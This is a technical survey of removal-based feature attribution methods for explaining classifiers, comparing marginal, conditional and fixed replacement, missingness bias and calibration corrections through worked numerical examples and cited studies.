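Suppose a model gives a class a probability of 0.9 if feature x1 is 1, and 0.1 otherwise. It ignores a second feature, x2. In the data, each feature is 1 half of the time, and the two agree in 90% of cases. For an input where both are 1, removing x1 gives these results:

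| What replaces x1 | Probability after removal | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed value 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| The mean, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| The fixed value 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Draws from all cases (marginal) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Draws from cases where x2 is 1 (conditional) | 0.82 | 0.08 |

Marginal replacement draws x1 from its overall distribution, so half of the draws are 1 and the average predicted probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. Conditional replacement draws x1 from its distribution given the remaining features. When x2 is 1, x1 is 1 in 90% of cases, so the average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The drop is small because x1 can usually be inferred from x2.

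Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's 2008 paper contains both versions. Its formula (5) defines the prediction without feature i as

p(c | x without i) = Σ p(a | x without i) · p(c | x with feature i set to a),

where c is the class and the sum runs over the feature's possible values a. The weights p(a | x without i) are conditional on the other features. These are hard to estimate when there are many features, so the working formula (6) puts the overall frequency p(a) in their place. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that this treats the feature as independent of the others. In the example, formula (5) gives a drop of 0.08 and formula (6) gives 0.40, so anyone who cites the 2008 method should say which one they computed.

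The 2008 paper also considered marking the feature's value as unknown, which few classifiers allow, and retraining the classifier without the feature. Retraining takes too much computation for large networks, and it describes a new model instead of the one that made the prediction.

Covert and colleagues catalogue the replacements that published methods use. The table lists the main ones, with the cost for each coalition.

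| Replacement | What it assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | the value stands for "nothing here" | one query |
| Mean | an average value is neutral, and possible | one query |
| Deletion or a mask token (text) | the model reads the altered text normally | one query |
| Blur (images) | the information is in the fine detail | one query |
| Marginal sampling | unusual combinations do not upset the model | one query per draw |
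| Conditional sampling | the analyst knows how the features depend on each other | one query per draw, plus a model of the data |
| Generated content | the generator's output looks like real data | one query per draw, plus running the generator |

### Fixed values and their blind spot

A fixed replacement value works best when it means something for the feature it replaces. In a credit file, replacing three previous defaults with zero compares the applicant with someone who has never defaulted. But a living patient cannot have a blood pressure of zero. In images, zero can be black or grey, depending on whether the software subtracts the average colour before passing the image to the network.

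Replacing a removed feature with its mean can give the model a value that the feature never takes. In the example, no case has an x1 of 0.5, and the model's rule gives the same output for 0.5 as for 0. Using the mean gives the same result as averaging the output over the feature's values only when the output is linear in the feature.

With any fixed replacement, a feature that already equals its replacement scores zero, no matter how heavily the model relies on it, because removing it changes nothing. This is why the fixed value 1 gives a drop of zero in the example. Similarly, if the replacement for image patches is black, a patch that is already black scores zero. In a linear model with the mean as the replacement, an applicant with exactly average income scores zero for income, even if income has the largest coefficient.

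Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend this zero in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They discuss an example from Sundararajan and Najmi in which the output is x1 + x2 and each feature is either 1 or 2. Suppose x1 is 2 in 90% of cases and x2 is 2 in 10%. At (2,2), marginal replacement gives x1 a score of 0.1 and x2 a score of 0.9, although the function treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value contributes more to the difference between this output and the average, and that a value equal to its mean contributes nothing. This is a good answer for someone asking why the prediction is unusual, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model uses the feature.

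Averaging over many replacements can still hide a model's reliance on a feature, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 when a feature is −1, 0 and 1, and the three values are equally common. When the feature is 0, the marginal average is 0.5 and the drop is zero, although either of the other values would change the probability by 0.4. An analyst checking for reliance should therefore examine the change from each replacement and report the largest change as well as the mean.

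The tabular version of LIME avoids the blind spot in categorical columns because it draws replacements only from values other than the original. In the example, it would always change x1 from 1 to 0. Covert and colleagues object that this is not strictly a removal, because the outcome still depends on the original value. But a guaranteed change is an advantage for detecting whether the classifier relies on a feature.

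### Sampling from the data

Marginal sampling requires only some rows of data. The analyst takes the missing values from a random row, queries the model, repeats this and averages the predictions. When several features are missing, KernelSHAP takes them all from the same row, so they fit each other but not necessarily the features that remain. Quantitative Input Influence draws each missing feature separately, so the replacement values may not fit each other either. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method draws each value uniformly from the feature's range. If incomes in the data range from zero to $10 million, about half of the replacement incomes will be above $5 million, however rare such incomes are.

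All three create combinations of feature values that never occur, such as a man's medical record with a pregnancy in it. The model had no training on such records, so its output for them could be almost anything.

Conditional sampling avoids these combinations but requires the distribution of the missing features given the remaining ones. Counting matching rows works for a handful of yes-or-no columns but quickly fails beyond that. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme case in which every value in the input is unique in the data. Once any feature is known, the only matching row is the input itself, so the first feature added gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same Shapley value, whatever the model does. In their data on 442 diabetes patients, adding a tiny amount of noise was enough to cause this. They tried counting rows within 0.1 or 0.2 standard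 deviations of the input as matches, but the two settings gave different scores and they saw no clear way to choose between them.

The alternative is to model the data. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), Aas, Jullum and Løland draw the missing features from a normal distribution, a more flexible Gaussian copula, or nearby rows. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues train a neural network to generate the missing features or to predict v(S) directly. Any error in these models affects the scores and looks like a property of the classifier.

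### The dispute over marginal and conditional replacement

Researchers debate this choice mostly for Shapley values, because removing groups of features increases the disagreement. In the example, the two value functions differ only when x2 is kept and x1 is removed.

| Features kept | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x1 only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| x2 only | 0.50 | 0.82 |
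| both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With conditional replacement, x1 adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.08 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.24. x2, which the classifier doesn't use, adds 0.32 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.16. With marginal replacement, the Shapley values are 0.40 for x1 and zero for x2.

Under either method, the leave-one-out score is zero for a feature the model does not use. The risk with conditional replacement is that a feature the model does use also scores close to zero. If x1 and x2 always agreed, the conditional drop for x1 would be exactly zero.

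Janzing and colleagues consider it simply wrong to give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. In their example, the output is x1, and the two features, x1 and x2, are coin flips that always match. Conditional Shapley values give the unused x2 as much credit as x1. They think the mistake comes from confusing a feature of a person with the number someone enters into the algorithm. A person's height and weight depend on each other, but an analyst can enter any height with any weight. The entered numbers cause the output, so the right experiment sets some of them and leaves the others at their usual distribution, which is marginal replacement.

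Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley explanations, in 2017. They gave it a conditional definition but approximated it with marginal sampling, which was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal approach is right and the conditional definition is wrong, and they wrote their paper partly to stop others from changing the approximation to match the definition more closely.

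Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion but prefer a single fixed baseline. They trained a linear model on the diabetes data that used only three of the ten features. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven, while a fixed baseline gave them zero. They worry that in an audit, an explanation could make a model appear to use a forbidden feature that it ignores.

On the other side, Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the rules of probability. For an accurate classifier, the scores then reflect how well each feature predicts the label. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use. They trained a classifier to predict from ten yes-or-no answers whether someone had taken LSD, then trained 1,024 more, one for each subset of the answers. The average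 gain in accuracy from adding an answer agreed with the original classifier's conditional Shapley values but not with its marginal ones.

They object to marginal replacement mainly because it tests models on inputs the models weren't built to handle. To show that this causes errors, they made artificial data with 20 features that were normally all near 0 or all near 1. In 1% of cases, the first five features were near the opposite value, and a detector learned to identify these outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five highest scores. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the data had very little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement did far better at every noise level. Marginal replacement failed because it mixed values from different rows, which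 created new outliers, so the detector still reported an outlier after the five unusual features were removed.

Frye and colleagues' other experiment is more open to interpretation. They trained a network on census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, but its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero. The conditional Shapley values were similar for both networks. Frye and colleagues describe this as hidden dependence. Janzing and colleagues could answer that the new network doesn't use the entry for sex, since changing it has no effect. Both descriptions fit the facts, but an auditor who took the marginal score to mean that the network now treats men and women differently from before would be wrong for nearly everyone in the data.

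Chen and colleagues say the choice depends on whether someone is asking about the model or about the data. Marginal scores had done worse in their gene experiment, but they improved in a follow-up that used a training penalty to spread the model's weight over correlated genes. With the weight spread this way, the marginal scores also divided credit among those genes. This suggests that someone who wants to learn about the data can change the model instead of the replacement.

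Their answer seems right, but each choice brings a different practical problem. An analyst asking about the model needs marginal or fixed replacement, and has to check that impossible inputs are not producing the scores, as they did in the outlier experiment. Conditional replacement is the right choice for questions about the data, but it depends on a second model that may be wrong. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent, so computing both on a sample of inputs shows how much the choice affects the scores.

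*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option for people who know the causal relationships between the features. Setting a feature also changes the features it causes. If x1 and x2 in the example share a common cause, setting x2 doesn't change x1, so the scores are the same as with marginal replacement and x2 gets zero. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 makes x1 likely to be 1, so x2 gets 0.16, as with conditional replacement.

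### When the model or the input changes slightly

Suppose a developer retrains the model from the example, and the new version uses x2 the way the old one used x1. The two versions agree on 90% of cases. The marginal Shapley values of x1 and x2 switch from 0.40 and 0 to 0 and 0.40, while the conditional ones only move from 0.24 and 0.16 to 0.16 and 0.24.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how much the scores can change when one model is replaced by another. With conditional replacement, the change is at most a constant times the largest difference between the two models on realistic inputs. With marginal or fixed replacement, the limit depends on the largest difference on any input, including impossible ones. They tested this on a classifier with four features, the first two of which were always identical. Moving a coefficient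 of 5 from the first feature to the second left every realistic prediction unchanged. The conditional scores hardly moved, but the marginal and fixed scores could change a lot. This gap between the conditional scores and the other two narrowed as they made the first two features less alike.

This matters for security because someone can alter a model's behaviour on impossible inputs to produce a harmless-looking explanation without changing any prediction on real inputs. However, an analyst does not always want stability. If an applicant can edit x2 on a form without changing x1, the two versions of the model in the example respond differently, and the marginal scores correctly reflect that difference.

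Conditional scores are stable when the model changes, but less so when the input changes. Lin and colleagues show that a small change to a known feature can shift the whole distribution of the missing features, particularly if one feature is nearly a combination of the others. In their simulations with strongly correlated features, the worst changes in scores were larger with conditional replacement than with the other two replacement methods. The proofs also assume that the analyst knows the conditional distribution exactly, which is rare in practice.

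### Suppressor variables

A model can rely on a feature that has no relation to the label, because the feature helps it cancel out irrelevant variation in another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Suppose a warehouse has boxes that weigh 1 kg or 2 kg when empty, and the contents of a full box weigh 1 kg. Half of the boxes are the 2 kg kind and half are full, independently of each other. A model predicts whether a box is full from its total weight and its empty weight. It gives "full" a probability of 0.9 if the total is at least 1 kg more than the empty weight, and 0.1 otherwise. The empty weight alone doesn't help predict whether a box is full, since half of the boxes of each kind are full.

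For a 1 kg box with a total weight of 2 kg, removing the empty weight lowers the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.5, because a total of 2 kg could be a full light box or an empty heavy one. Marginal and conditional replacement both give this drop of 0.40, so neither prevents a suppressor like the empty weight from being scored as important. The marginal Shapley value is even higher for the empty weight (0.30) than for the total weight (0.10), while the conditional values are 0.20 each.

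The scores correctly show that the model needs the empty weight, but it would be a mistake to conclude that light boxes tend to be full. In medicine, this kind of mistake can lead researchers to study the wrong part of the body. Zintgraf and colleagues note that people often explain brain-scan classifiers by plotting their linear weights, and they cite a warning from Haufe and colleagues (2014) that these weights can mislead. A brain region could get a large weight only because it picks up the same scanner noise as another region, which helps the model subtract that noise.

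A simple check is to compare each high-scoring feature with the label in the data, ignoring the other features. A feature that has a high score but no relation to the label on its own is either a suppressor or matters only in combination with other features, and in either case it would be wrong to describe it as a risk factor.

### Images

Covering part of a photograph with grey takes little computation, but it can leave a lot of information behind. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) took 1,000 photographs of birds, filled in the outline of each bird in four ways and had a classifier label the resulting images.

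| What fills the bird's outline | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Background from an inpainting network | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting replaces the bird with generated content that fits the surroundings, such as sky or branches. A blurred or grey bird still has the shape of a bird, which helps explain why the classifier often recognised it. In a separate test on 2,000 photographs, blurring the whole picture left an average confidence of 0.32 in the original class, compared with 0.001 for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. Accuracy was lowest with noise, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the bird and how much from the effect of the noise itself.

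Agarwal and Nguyen then put the inpainting network into existing explanation methods. When they slid a grey patch over areas outside the object, the probability changed by an average of 0.09, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted patch. Some of the grey patch's effect therefore came from the classifier reacting to the patch itself, a problem known as missingness bias. Inpainting also made the maps somewhat better at locating objects. With LIME, the share of photographs in which the map missed the object fell from 28.05% to 26.55%. With the sliding patch, it fell from 41.9% to 38.95%, about the same as drawing a box around the whole photograph. Locating the object is also an imperfect test of an explanation, because the classifier may be using the background.

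Inpainting is also slow. The network took about 0.2 seconds per picture on a graphics card, and the sliding patch had 4,356 positions, so inpainting alone would take up to 15 minutes per map. It also works much worse on large gaps than on small ones. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and used the network to fill in everything else, it put feathers and beaks in the background. This is a serious problem for Shapley values, which depend on coalitions where most of the picture is missing.

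Before these networks, Zintgraf and colleagues used a simpler form of conditional replacement. They removed patches of 10 by 10 pixels and drew replacements from a normal distribution conditioned on a border of surrounding pixels. They compared this with marginal replacement, which used patches from the same position in other photographs. The conditional maps concentrated more on the object. In a photograph of a saxophone, marginal replacement gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

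That difference follows from the definition of conditional replacement, under which a patch scores highly only if the classifier uses it and the surrounding pixels do not predict it. The middle of a plain red door could therefore get a low score even if the classifier relies on redness, because the rest of the door predicts its color. Zintgraf and colleagues judged the maps by eye, so the neater results do not prove that conditional replacement describes the classifier better. Each map took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network, with ten sampled replacements per patch.

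### Text

A word can be removed from text by deleting it, replacing it with a special token, or substituting other words. Deletion leaves only real words but can break the grammar or reverse the meaning, as when "not" is deleted from "not good". A special token keeps the other words in position, but a classifier that wasn't trained with the token may respond to it in unexpected ways.

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier that gave the film review sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally fills unused space, lowered the probability to 0.890. The drop was 0.089, but few people would say the comma contributed that much to the positive sentiment.

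Kim and colleagues instead use conditional replacement with a language model. They hide a word, use the model BERT to estimate how likely every other word is in that position, and average the classifier's probabilities with these likelihoods as weights. The hidden word's score is the resulting fall in log-odds. Replacing the comma with "not" would have lowered the probability to 0.457, but "not" had an estimated likelihood of only 0.002 there, so it hardly affects the average. BERT's vocabulary has over 30,000 entries, so trying them all would take over 600,000 queries for a 20-word sentence. Kim and colleagues avoid most of these queries by skipping words with a likelihood below 0.00001.

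A test of the method used film reviews in which people had labelled each word as positive, negative or neutral. Over 500 explanations, the average score of neutral words was 0.053 with likely substitutes and 0.175 with the padding token. The lower score is encouraging but not decisive, because using likely substitutes tends to make all scores smaller. Comparing rankings avoids that problem. In 100 sentences, the ten highest-scoring words included 72% of the positive words with likely substitutes and 64% with the padding token.

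Using likely substitutes also means that the score compares a word with the words that usually appear in its place, rather than with its absence. In a review that called a film a bit disappointing, "bit" counted against the negative label, since alternatives such as "very" would have made the complaint stronger. Replacing "bit" with the padding token did not reveal this effect. But likely substitutes can also hide important words. If the rest of a review is full of praise, a language model will mostly replace "brilliant" with "wonderful" and "superb", so the score of "brilliant" will be close to zero even if the classifier relies on it.

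## When the model reacts to the masking itself

Even replacement values sampled to fit their surroundings can themselves affect a classifier's prediction. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, tried Zintgraf and colleagues' sampled patches on a photograph that the network VGG19 labelled "ptarmigan" with a probability of 0.44. Replacing the bird lowered the probability by 0.25, to 0.19, and replacing some of the background lowered it by 0.28, to 0.16, which makes the background seem more important than the bird. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the patches, which didn't resemble anything in a real photograph. When they used a neural network to generate more realistic patches, replacing the background hardly changed the output.

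*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger of such unfamiliar inputs with two classes and two features, x and y, where x alone can tell the classes apart. Setting y to zero moves every point into a region with no training data, where the boundary between the classes depends on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, so y looks essential.

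### Drops that are too large or too small

A black patch has a colour and an outline, and both can carry information about the class. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this distorts the probability drop in both directions. When they blacked out a prairie grouse, the network often predicted "black grouse", another bird, so the drop was too large. Blacking out a pair of sunglasses left a black patch shaped like sunglasses, so the drop was too small.

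To isolate the effect of the outline, they cut each mask into quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask covers the same amount of the image but no longer has the object's shape. It also uncovers parts of the object, which should help the network. But with T-shirts, accuracy was sometimes higher when a shirt-shaped mask hid the whole shirt than when a rearranged mask left parts of it visible.

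Confidence can also stay high when an input no longer makes sense. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Given a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the deletions had left only the word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The reading questions shrank to 2.3 words on average, and people's scores on a sample of them fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 after the deletions.

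Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. In the reading task, the passage stayed intact, so the model may also have picked a likely answer without using the question much. In that case, the small drops accurately reflected how little the model relied on the deleted words. In another example, the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The passage gave different locations for the two teams, so deleting "Broncos" made the question unanswerable, but the model's confidence hardly changed. As Feng and colleagues say, this is a flaw in the model rather than in the score.

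The scores were also unstable. In one question, deleting a single unimportant word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important. The networks were small and each was built for one task, so the figures may not apply to current language models.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found the same problem in images. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, remained confident when 95% of an image was masked and people could recognise nothing in the remaining pixels. On the larger ImageNet collection, border pixels alone were enough to train and test a classifier. Such patterns therefore predict the labels in these data, even if they mean nothing to a person. When a classifier is confident on a nearly empty input, it may be reacting to the masking or really relying on the few pixels left,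 and we can't tell which from one probability.

### Missingness bias and its measure

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in predictions caused by the marks that removal leaves, not by the loss of information. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by counting predicted classes. Let p_k be the share of clean inputs for which the model predicts class k, and q_k the share after random masking. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the second set of shares from the first:

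bias = Σ q_k ln(q_k / p_k)

The bias is zero when each label's share of the predictions is the same with and without masking. Suppose a model labels 60% of clean brain scans "tumour" and 40% "healthy", and masking changes this to 20% and 80%. The bias is then 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4), or −0.220 + 0.555 = 0.335.

Even an ideal classifier can get a high score on this measure. If a mask hides the whole scan, the best estimate is a 0.6 probability of a tumour for every patient. The predicted class is then always "tumour", and the bias is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, even though the probabilities are right. The measure can also miss real errors. If masking turns ten tumour predictions into healthy ones and ten healthy predictions into tumour ones, the share of each class stays the same and the bias is zero.

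### Crosswords and mask tokens

The term comes from Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. As they removed more squares, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph with scattered black squares slightly resembles. The predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant squares first, and with a quarter of the image gone, they had little to do with what was still visible.

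The shift was measured by the entropy of the predicted classes, which is highest when the model predicts all classes equally often. If the clean predictions are evenly spread over K classes, the KL measure equals ln K minus this entropy, so both measures rank shifts in the same order.

The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same photographs with eight different mask colours and compared the top-ranked squares for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the rankings from two colours matched hardly more often than two random rankings would. An analyst who used grey and one who used green would therefore have reported mostly different squares for the same prediction.

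Vision transformers avoid much of this problem because they process an image as a set of separate patches, so the analyst can leave a patch out instead of choosing a colour to cover it. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested mostly kept its prediction, or changed it to something related, after large parts of the image were removed. Convolutional networks need a complete rectangle of pixels. For these, Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, which carries the mask through the network and fills the edges of the hole from neighbouring values at every layer.

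Removing the most relevant squares first should lower accuracy more than removing squares at random, so the opposite result is a warning sign that the model is reacting to the masking. Their results show this with black squares. ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all amounts of masking, was 0.34 when they removed the most relevant squares first and 0.18 when they removed squares at random. The relevant squares tend to be next to each other, so blacking them out makes the image look less like a maze. With layer masking, the averages were in the expected order, at 0.48 for most relevant first and 0.58 for random.

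*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021), the main early study for text, describes a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Replacing any word with a mask token produces the same input, which never appeared in training. Suppose two training runs both give "good" a probability of 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. Removing "good" then lowers the probability by 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

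Hase and colleagues solve this by including masked text in training. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5 to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. It also reduced the measured drops. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they used random search to look for the words whose removal lowered confidence most. Removing them lowered confidence by 56 points in an ordinary model and by 32 points in one trained on masked text.

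They think the ordinary model's drops were too large, because it is easy to find removals that push an unfamiliar input to an extreme probability. But the masked copies kept the original label even with 95% of the words missing, so training also rewarded the new model for keeping its answer when the evidence was gone. Both effects make drops smaller, and this experiment cannot separate them.

A model trained on masked inputs can still use cues from the mask. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a network trained with grey patches coped with the grey but still used the mask's outline to predict classes such as sunglasses. Qin and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which one network chose pixels and a second learned to classify images from them. The second network reached 72% accuracy from a single irrelevant pixel, because the first had learned to encode the label in the pixel's position.

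### A linear correction of the logits

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and correct its outputs. Their main example is a vision transformer trained on brain scans. It correctly detected a tumour in a complete scan, but when they masked irrelevant patches, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The model was biased towards "healthy" on masked scans in general, even when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

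The correction takes the logits z for a masked input and computes

z′ = Wz + b,

where W is a square matrix and b is a list of constants, one per class. For four classes this is only 20 numbers. If masking lowered the log-odds of "tumour" by 3 on every scan, adding 3 back would be enough. The matrix allows more complicated changes, such as a shift that depends on the other logits.

To fit W and b, Sridhar and colleagues pair each masked input with the class the model predicted for the unmasked input, and minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −ln(corrected probability of that class). Because the bias varies with the amount of masking, they recommend a separate correction for each level, for example one for each additional sixteenth of the patches masked. Fitting takes a few seconds. The loss is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

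They tested the method on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It reduced the KL bias from 0.170 to 0.009 on one of the three imaging datasets and from 0.102 to 0.00002 on one of the three tabular datasets. On that tabular dataset, the model's built-in handling of missing values raised the bias to 0.213. Retraining the whole model on masked inputs gave the lowest bias on the brain scans, 0.0007. A single correction for all levels usually did worse than retraining, so much of the method's success comes from fitting each level separately. The method also improved accuracy on masked inputs.

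The evidence about explanations is thinner. After the correction, the brain-scan patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were better at preserving the prediction when only those patches were kept. The model also became less sensitive to losing those patches, which Sridhar and colleagues count as an improvement. But Hase and colleagues interpret the same quantity in the opposite way, taking a larger fall to mean that a ranking found the right features. A smaller fall could mean that the correction removed false drops or that it hid real ones.

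### Can the correction hide real drops?

The target for every masked scan is the clean prediction, even if the mask covers the tumour, which is a reason to worry. But the correction has access only to the logits, so at best it can estimate how often scans with those logits had each clean prediction.

Suppose the model predicts "tumour" for 100 clean scans and "healthy" for another 100. With half of the patches masked, its probability of a tumour takes one of two values:

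| Raw probability of tumour | Clean prediction "tumour" | Clean prediction "healthy" | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 80 scans, tumour visible | 4 scans | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 20 scans, tumour hidden | 96 scans | 0.17 |

The raw model classifies all 200 masked scans as healthy. The corrected probabilities are the shares of each row that were originally "tumour", 80/84 and 20/116. With the correction, hiding the tumour lowers the probability by 0.78 instead of 0.10, so in this example the bias was obscuring most of the drop.

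The opposite can happen when very little is masked. Suppose removing one patch lowers the probability of a tumour from 0.99 to 0.60, and 98% of scans with a masked probability of 0.60 had a clean prediction of "tumour". The correction then turns 0.60 into 0.98. The full scan gets a corrected probability close to 1, because without masking the target is always the model's top class, and scaling up the logits always reduces the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum without masking, and the result depends on when the fitting stops. The drop shrinks from 0.39 to about 0.02. The corrected number estimates whether the model would give this label to the full input, not how confident it is in the label on the masked input.

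Leave-one-out scores are the most vulnerable to this problem because they remove only one feature. Shapley values also use heavily masked inputs, where the correction can help more.

Feng and colleagues had trained their models towards the opposite target, maximum uncertainty on reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, and the shortest reading questions that preserved the answer grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0. Their target is wrong when the evidence survives the masking, and the clean prediction is wrong as a target when the evidence is gone. Random masking will produce some inputs of each kind. Where someone has marked the relevant area, as radiologists often do with tumours, an analyst can test the correction by comparing masks that cover the tumour with equally large masks that don't. If the corrected probability is about the same for both but the raw one was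 not, the correction is hiding real drops.

### Calibration at each level of masking

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) uses the true labels instead. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so predictions with a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Many models are roughly calibrated on ordinary inputs but badly calibrated on masked ones.

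Their main theorem concerns the predictive power of a coalition S, which is how much the average loss falls when the model can use the features in S, compared with having everything masked. The loss is −ln(probability of the true label). They prove that

predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error.

The baseline bias is the KL divergence between the true class frequencies and the model's output when every feature is masked. The information term is the mutual information between the model's output and the label, or how much the output reduces uncertainty about the label. The calibration error is the average KL divergence between the true frequencies and the model's predicted probabilities given only the features in S.

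For example, suppose half of all patients have a tumour, and the model gives a fully masked scan a tumour probability of 0.1. When the features in S are unmasked, it gives half of the scans 0.6 and the other half 0.05, while the true tumour frequencies in these groups are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss with everything masked | 1.204 |
| Loss with the features in S | 0.449 |
| Predictive power | 0.755 |
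| Baseline bias | 0.511 |
| Information | 0.368 |
| Calibration error | 0.123 |

Knowing the label with certainty would provide ln 2, or 0.693, nats of information, so a predictive power of 0.755 is more than any features could provide. The excess comes from the model's poor prediction on the blank scan. This baseline bias cancels in a leave-one-out comparison because it is the same with and without the feature. The difference in predictive power is then the information lost plus the increase in calibration error, so a feature can look important across a dataset only because removing it worsens the model's calibration.

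To reduce the error, Decker and colleagues divide all logits by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. Engineers normally fit one temperature on clean inputs, but Decker and colleagues fit a separate one for each level of masking. For each level, they use ten masked versions of each of 200 labelled examples. The table shows the largest calibration error at any level for four ImageNet classifiers, with masked pixels set to zero.

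| Classifier | Uncorrected | One temperature | One per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

The usual single temperature made the vision transformer's (ViT's) errors worse. Errors mostly grew with the amount of masking, but ResNet50's were largest when little was masked, so no single adjustment would suit all models.

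Calibration alone doesn't make an explanation good, since a model that always outputs the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated and uses no features. Decker and colleagues therefore tested the explanation scores too. On the tabular dataset Electricity, retraining without the three top-ranked features raised the loss by 33% when the features were ranked by corrected scores and by 24% when they were ranked by the original ones. The correction also made scores more stable under tiny changes to an image. For the vision transformer with zeroed pixels, the average change in scores fell from 1.50 to 1.16 for LIME and from 1.04 to 0.88 for leave-one-out. The retraining result is more convincing than the stability result, because scores can be stable and still be wrong.

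Temperature scaling cannot remove the brain-scan model's bias toward "healthy", because dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest. A masked scan with a tumour probability of 0.12 moves to 0.38 at a temperature of 4, and the probability approaches 0.5 as the temperature rises further but never exceeds it. The KL measure of missingness bias counts only predicted classes, so temperature doesn't change it. In one of Sridhar and colleagues' comparisons, it was 0.170 before temperature scaling and 0.165 after, presumably because the random masks differed. A model can have low calibration error and a strong class bias, or the reverse, so it is worth measuring both.

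### A bound with no practical content

The three-part formula describes averages over a dataset. For a single prediction, Decker and colleagues offer a bound on the distance between the actual scores φ and the scores φ* that a perfectly calibrated version of the model would get. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) Σ (φ_i − φ*_i)² ≤ 2C + √(8 ln(1/δ)),

where d is the number of features and C is the largest calibration error for any coalition.

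At δ = 0.05, the last term is √(8 × 2.996), or 4.9. A Shapley value of a probability is an average of differences between probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. Two such values differ by at most 2, and the left side cannot exceed 4. The bound is therefore uninformative at this δ, whatever the calibration error. Even if C is zero, the bound is below 4 only when δ is above 0.135. The right side would have to be 0.01 to guarantee a typical error of 0.1 per feature, and the bound would then hold with a probability of about 0.00001.

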